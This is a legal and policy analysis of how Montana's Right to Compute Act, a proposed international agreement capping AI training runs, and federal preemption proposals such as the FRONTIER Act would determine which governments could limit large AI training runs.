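The Act would obstruct state officials who tried to enforce the agreement before Congress did. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, several governors pledged to meet its goals through state policy. If a Montana governor similarly told the environment department to refuse generator permits to any site planning a training run above 10^24 operations, an affected company could sue under the Act, as it could if the department were enforcing an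 unlawful presidential order. The lawsuit could easily last longer than the training run. The department could cite the agreement as evidence of a compelling interest, but that alone would not satisfy the strict test.

The department might reply that the Montana Legislature barred any reading of the Act that preempts "federal laws". That reply would be good if Congress had passed a statute but poor if the president had only signed an agreement, because after *Medellín* an agreement that courts cannot enforce probably would not count as a federal law for this purpose.

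Asking states to run the programme, as Congress does with much of the Clean Air Act, could cause another delay. A Montana agency would need authority to limit training, and its rules would have to satisfy the Right to Compute Act unless the state legislature made an exception. If Montana declined, federal officials could run the programme there, but they would need their own staff and rules. Congress could avoid this delay by having a federal agency run the whole programme from the start.

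Once a federal statute was in force, neither the Act nor a right to compute in Montana's constitution could delay the central parts of the agreement, because federal law prevails over state statutes and state constitutions.

Quick changes to thresholds could be hard to enforce in any state, not only Montana. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the international body could immediately lower a threshold for thirty days in an emergency, but the new threshold might not bind American companies. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that countries had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, after the United States joined it. Congress would need to let a federal agency adopt new thresholds quickly by regulation.

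### Why state law would be no excuse abroad

Other countries would not have to accept Montana law as a justification for an American breach. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a country "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify failing to perform a treaty. The Convention applies to binding written agreements between countries whatever their title, so calling the deal an "agreement" would not avoid the rule. China has joined the Convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, although the State Department treats many of its provisions as customary law that binds every country.

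The *Medellín* dispute shows that domestic and international law can reach different results. The Supreme Court allowed Texas to carry out the execution, and in January 2009 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken its obligations by letting it happen. The breach had few practical consequences for the United States.

A breach of the MIRI agreement could have much worse consequences. Suppose a Montana company trained a model with 10^25 operations while Congress was still debating the statute. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. The United States could block a formal finding against itself, because the coalition's Executive Council decides by consensus. But the draft would let China respond to credible evidence without waiting for a finding. China could start with measures such as sanctions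 and, as a last resort or in an emergency, launch a cyberattack or a military strike on the data centre. If China met the draft's conditions for such action, the United States would have agreed not to retaliate.

Congress could reduce that danger by passing the domestic ban before the president ratified the agreement. The United States usually passes the necessary statutes before it ratifies a treaty, but it did not do so for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

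## How federal preemption proposals would treat right-to-compute laws

Congress could preempt (override) a right-to-compute law by banning large training runs, but the main federal proposals since 2025 would mostly stop states from regulating AI. None of them would clearly preempt a right-to-compute law, and some would block state limits on training much more firmly than Montana's Act does.

### Ceilings and floors

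Congress can preempt state law in two ways. Ceiling preemption bars states from adding stricter rules. For example, Congress provides for a national fuel economy standard for new cars, and no state may set its own. Floor preemption sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum must pay the higher one.

A federal ceiling and a right-to-compute law can both stop a state from limiting AI training. Congress imposes the ceiling on the state, whereas a right-to-compute law is the state legislature's own restriction on its agencies and counties. The ceiling is much stronger because state legislators cannot override it. Montana's legislators can pass a training cap and exempt it from the Right to Compute Act by an ordinary vote, but they cannot exempt it from a federal statute. A county with good enough evidence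 can also satisfy the Act's strict test, but evidence would not save a restriction that a federal ceiling preempts.

The worst outcome for supporters of a training ban would be for Congress to bar states from regulating AI development without setting a federal limit of its own. A company could then train a model with 10^27 operations in any state, and no state legislature, governor or county could forbid it, whether or not the state had a right-to-compute law.

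If Congress set only a minimum standard, or floor, states could still impose stricter rules, and each state's own law would determine which of its officials could do so. Right-to-compute laws therefore matter most if Congress sets a floor or does nothing.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Senators later tried to make certain federal funds conditional on states not enforcing their AI laws, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Congress also left similar language out of that year's defence bill (McGuireWoods Consulting, *Executive Order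 Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption*, 2026).

The House text made an exception for laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, which fairly describes a right-to-compute law. Montana could therefore have kept its restrictions on agencies and counties. It would probably have had to give up the Act's one safety duty, the requirement for a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure. States could not have enforced a cap on training until 2035.

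### Pressure on the states without a statute

President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same results through his own officials. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on 11 December as Executive Order 14365, does not itself cancel any state law. It has four main parts that affect states:

1. The attorney general sets up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of light regulation.
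2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
3. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allows.
4. Two presidential advisers draft a recommendation to Congress for a national law that preempts conflicting state laws.

These measures pose little risk to Montana. The order also lets the Commerce Department identify state laws that promote AI innovation, and the state's Right to Compute Act would be an obvious candidate.

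Under an exemption in the fourth part, the advisers may not propose preempting lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". An earlier draft of the order lacked this exemption, according to *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*, an analysis by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

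The exemption can be read in two ways. If "infrastructure" modifies only "data center", the exemption covers all state laws on AI compute, including Montana's Act and a cap on training operations. If it also modifies "AI compute", the exemption covers only laws on physical facilities. A right-to-compute law would still qualify because it protects those facilities, but a cap on training operations probably would not. The second reading fits the reference to permitting better.

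The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the order breaks the administration's promise to spare state data-centre laws. The order's text partly supports this claim, because the exemption limits only what the advisers may recommend. The task force could still sue over a data-centre law, and the Commerce Department could still list it.

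A lawsuit against a state training cap would not be easy to win, though. With no federal statute to cite, the task force would probably argue that the cap interferes with interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. A cap on training inside New York that treated local and outside companies alike would interfere less with other states than the pork rule did.

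The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaces state AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a statement on companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological ends. It argued that Colorado's AI Act appeared to force companies to do this, and that federal rules implicitly override such a state law wherever the two conflict. Colorado had replaced the Act by then.

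Two civil-liberties groups filed objections on the last day for comments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2026) argued that complying with a state consumer law is not deceptive and that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026) also argued that the agency lacks this authority, and added that it would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate. The argument about authority is strong, because an agency can displace state law only within the power Congress gave it.

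Even if courts accepted the agency's theory, it would not affect right-to-compute laws or limits on the number of operations used in training, because neither regulates what a model answers.

### What the White House asked Congress to pass

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their rules for their own use of AI, and their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes.

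The exemption is narrower than the one in the December order because it protects decisions about location and no longer mentions compute. The framework also calls for Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. A state cap on training runs would plainly regulate development, so the ban would cover it.

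The framework would not replace such a cap with a federal one. It opposes creating any new federal body to make rules for AI, and it calls only for national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. If Congress enacted the framework as written, no level of government would limit large training runs.

Federal preemption would leave Montana's Act almost intact. The Act's only burden on AI companies is the infrastructure policy, and the zoning exemption would let each state decide how much power its counties have over data centres. CubCloud's lawsuit against Missoula, for example, could continue. Preemption would stop Montana from limiting training, but the state Act would still restrict how counties regulate data centres.

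The framework also comes close to right-to-compute language in that it would forbid states to "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. But this would protect the use of AI, not the computing behind it, and would bind only the states.

A federal right-to-compute statute could also bind federal agencies. If it copied Montana's test, the Commerce Department would have to prove that halting a dangerous training run was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. A later Congress could still override the statute with a training ban.

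### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause as covering state laws that specifically regulate model development.

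That wording would have suspended a state training cap but not a right-to-compute law, which restricts governments and covers computing of every kind. After three years, agencies and local governments in New York could again have used whatever powers state law gave them over training, while agencies and counties in Montana would still have had to pass the strict test.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

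Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states and their local governments from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks;
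- audits and other checks by outsiders;
- reports of safety incidents.

The word "new" probably means any duty beyond the federal ones, not just duties in laws passed after the bill. The narrower reading would spare existing laws, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

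The federal bill would not preempt Montana's Act, because the Act imposes obligations on governments, not developers. It would also leave in place the Act's requirements for AI in infrastructure, since the bill lets states regulate organisations that use AI.

#### Whether a state training cap would survive

The FRONTIER Act's effect on a state training cap is less certain. The second preempted area includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of training, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. That rules out a state licence for large runs. But the three areas do not mention a flat cap, which requires no disclosure, audit or report. Read literally, the bill would let New York ban large training runs even though the state could not require a licence for them.

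A developer would argue that the cap still conflicts with Congress's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal rule letting carmakers choose among safety devices preempted a state-law claim that Honda should have fitted airbags. The federal statute expressly preserved such claims in general, but the Court found that this one would defeat the rule's purpose. The developer would say that, in the FRONTIER Act, Congress chose to weigh each model's benefits against its risks, which a cap does not allow.

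New York would have a good answer in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company argued that federal control of nuclear safety displaced the ban. The Court upheld the ban 6 to 3 because federal law regulated what happens to uranium after mining but not mining on private land. The comparison is imperfect because the FRONTIER Act does deal with training. But its sponsors could have listed caps among the forbidden subjects and did not, so the state would probably have a slightly better case than the developer.

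#### Gaps in the federal rules

The clause would also leave some training runs with no catastrophic-risk rules. The federal duties begin above 10^26 operations, but the ban on state duties covers developers of any size. For example, the ten thousand chips described in the first section would finish a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in 58 days. The developer would not have to report the run to the federal government, and its state could not require a report. The new federal official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the gap would widen if better algorithms made smaller runs more dangerous.

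#### Federal emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would at least give the federal government some power over training. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The process would work like this:

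1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. The secretary then has 30 days from the request to decide.
3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
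4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Together, the two orders could stop a training run for up to 135 days, longer than the ten thousand chips would need to reach 10^26 operations. Wilful violation would carry up to ten years in prison. The government could meet the court's test far more easily than the strict test in Montana's Act, and a Montana state judge would have no role.

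This is still a much weaker tool than a training ban. The secretary would need evidence that a particular model was dangerous, perhaps before anyone had finished building it. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A later president could not use general emergency powers to halt several companies at once on those grounds.

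### Montana and New York compared

The comparison below shows who could restrict a training run above 10^26 operations in states with and without a right-to-compute law. The floor is based on the assumption that Congress would keep the emergency power in section 8.

| Federal law | Montana | New York |
|---|---|---|
| No statute | The legislature. Agencies and counties could act only if they met the strict test. | The legislature. Agencies and local governments could use any powers state law gives them. |
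| A ceiling on state regulation of AI development, with no federal training limit | Nobody, until Congress passed another law. | Nobody, until Congress passed another law. |
| The FRONTIER Act as introduced | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order. The legislature might be able to impose a flat cap. An agency or county cap would also have to meet the strict test. | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order. The legislature might be able to impose a flat cap, as might an agency or local government with the power to do so. |
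| A floor | The Commerce Secretary and the legislature. Agencies and counties could act only if they met the strict test. | The Commerce Secretary and the legislature. Agencies and local governments could use any powers state law gives them. |

The legislatures of the two states are in the same position in every row. The states differ in the position of their agencies and local governments, which matters most when a cap needs updating. If a New York agency lowered a cap under powers from the legislature, a developer challenging the change would usually have to show that the agency had acted unreasonably. A Montana agency would have to meet the strict test unless legislators had exempted it.

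Even a broad federal ceiling might not cover data centres. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California halt new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, but the justices accepted that California was protecting electricity customers from high costs. A state could similarly halt data centres to hold down power bills, even if Congress had taken over AI safety. Its concern about bills would have to be genuine, and speeches about superintelligence in the legislative record would help a developer argue that safety was the real reason.

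A New York town that restricted data centres to lower power bills would face the lenient rational-basis test. A Montana county that did the same would have to show that lower power bills are a compelling interest. Montana's Act would therefore give data-centre companies a protection that the federal ceiling would not.

### Who wants which kind

The technology industry wants one national standard. At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question is whether the country has a harmonised approach. He argued that differing rules cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

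CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate concerns businesses that use AI, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a training cap, which would constrain a handful of developers.

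Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary conflict rules could then deal with direct clashes between federal and state law. His approach would leave room for state training caps. If Congress set a limit of 10^26 operations and a state set one of 10^25, the two would not directly clash, because a company could obey both by staying under the lower figure.

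Some Republicans in the states oppose broad preemption as well. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator on the panel, wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Under that division, a training limit would be a federal matter. Even so, his bill would have required safety plans from developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze in the "Frontier AI Act", but that clause comes from the June draft, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on state duties has no end date.

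Governors of both parties have resisted losing their states' authority. In June 2025 a group of Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas urged congressional leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Neither episode was about limits on training.

The R Street Institute, which promotes right-to-compute laws, favours a federal ceiling on state AI regulation. Its analyst Adam Thierer praised Montana's bill, and its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* backs the March framework's call for preemption. Supporting both is consistent with wanting fewer restrictions on computing from any government, but less consistent with letting each state choose for itself, since a ceiling would also override states that had considered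 a right to compute and rejected it.

### The new Congress

The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 make a ceiling much less likely. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, preempting only state laws that are less protective than the federal bill. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models.

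A federal minimum that preempts weaker state laws would probably not preempt a right-to-compute law. The federal duties would bind developers in Montana directly, and the state's Act does not claim to excuse anyone from federal law, so a court would have nothing to strike down. Montana's legislature would still set the terms on which state officials could go beyond the federal minimum.

A state training cap would be harder to assess under a federal floor, because someone would have to decide whether it is "more protective". New York would argue that a cap protects people by preventing harmful models from being built. A developer might reply that the cap protects people less if it pushes training to places with weaker oversight, or that Congress meant to allow only stricter versions of its own reporting and audit rules. Trahan could settle this by stating in the bill that states may limit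 the size of training runs.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends, as will the bills to ban or pause AI development. A floor would have to get past a Senate filibuster and a president who has asked for the opposite, and a ceiling would need the support of a Democratic House. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

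The two sides could still compromise, perhaps by trading a temporary ceiling for the emergency powers in section 8. Supporters of a training ban would then need to check whether the deal included a federal limit on training, because states could not impose their own while the ceiling lasted.

For now, the first row of the table describes the law. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments than before, according to Lau and colleagues. Those states could pass training limits without waiting for Congress. Montana's legislature also meets in January and may change what its Act allows before Congress decides on preemption.
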